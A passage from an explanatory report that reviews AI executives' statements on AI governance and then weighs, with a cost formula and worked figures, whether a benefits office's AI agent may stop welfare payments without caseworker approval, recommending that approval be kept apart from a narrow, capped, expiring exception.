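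Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society must "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He would consider limits on AI that builds more powerful AI, and on uses that destroy jobs too quickly. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with his criticism of the slogans.

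The Straits Times noted that Amodei's reply didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios told Castro that it stood by its report. Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". By the end of the month, he and OpenAI's Greg Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

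The executives' public statements, then, hardly differ on whether AI should govern, but they leave unclear where completing a task ends and governing begins. Amodei's two positions are compatible in the case of a driverless car, because letting software brake doesn't give it power over the passenger's rights. Stopping a benefit payment is harder to classify because it is both a single task that an agent can complete from start to finish and an exercise of state power over someone who may depend on the money for rent.

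### May the agent stop payments without approval?

The head of casework's request concerns 100 proposed stops a month, part of the 700 refusals and payment changes that caseworkers now release. For each proposal, approval is worth keeping if the harm it prevents is greater than the cost of waiting and reviewing:

ecH > (1 − e)du + w

Here e is the share of proposals that are wrong, c is the share of those that caseworkers catch, and H is the cost of one wrong stop. On the other side, d is the delay in days, u is the overpayment per day that the office never recovers, and w is the cost of the review.

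The agent's error rate is 5%, and caseworkers caught 24 of its 30 errors, or 80%. Approval takes three days. Suppose the average benefit is €30 a day, the office recovers half of any overpayment, and three minutes of a caseworker's time cost €2. Then

0.05 × 0.8 × H > 0.95 × 3 × 15 + 2

so approval is worth keeping if a wrong stop costs more than about €1,120. Over a month, removing it would save €4,475 and let through five wrong stops instead of one.

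The cost of a wrong stop depends mostly on how long it lasts. If the office needs 21 days to correct one, it might spend €120 on staff time, and the recipient might pay €210 in interest and late fees. If one recipient in 20 also loses a home, and the office values that loss at €30,000, the average cost rises by €1,500, to €1,830. The four additional wrong stops would then cost €7,320 a month, so stops should still need a caseworker's approval. If the office could restart a payment within two days, before anyone was likely to lose a home, each wrong stop would cost about €140 and the agent could act alone.

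This result is sensitive to the estimates behind it. If one recipient in 50 lost a home, the cost of a wrong stop would fall to €930, and the calculation would favour the agent. It would also favour the agent if caseworkers caught only 40% of errors, even with the original risk to homes. The calculation also counts a loss to the office's budget the same as an equal loss to a family, which is much less able to bear it.

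The office can avoid most of this trade-off by changing the order of approvals. If it pays benefits monthly, a three-day delay causes an overpayment only when the next payment falls within those three days, as happens with about 10 of the 100 proposals. A caseworker could decide those 10 on the day they arrive, in about half an hour. Delay would then cost almost nothing. Approval would be worth keeping under every assumption above, because a wrong stop would only need to cost more than €50, or €100 if caseworkers caught only 40% of errors.

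In some places the law limits this choice. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their benefits. An accurate AI agent would not satisfy that requirement, even if someone quickly approved each of its decisions.

The director should therefore refuse the request but could allow one exception. About 20 of the 100 monthly stops are requested by the recipient, usually because they have found work. None of the 120 such proposals in the past six months was wrong, which puts the error rate below 2.5%, or at most one wrong stop every two months. The agent could carry out these requests alone if they come through the recipient's own account and the recipient confirms them by phone. The office would have to restart the payment within two days if the recipient objected, and software should limit the agent to five such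 stops a day in case of a sudden fault.

This would save only an hour of staff time a month, but the office would learn how the agent performs without prior approval, at little risk to anyone. The permission should expire after six months, or sooner if the provider changes the model.
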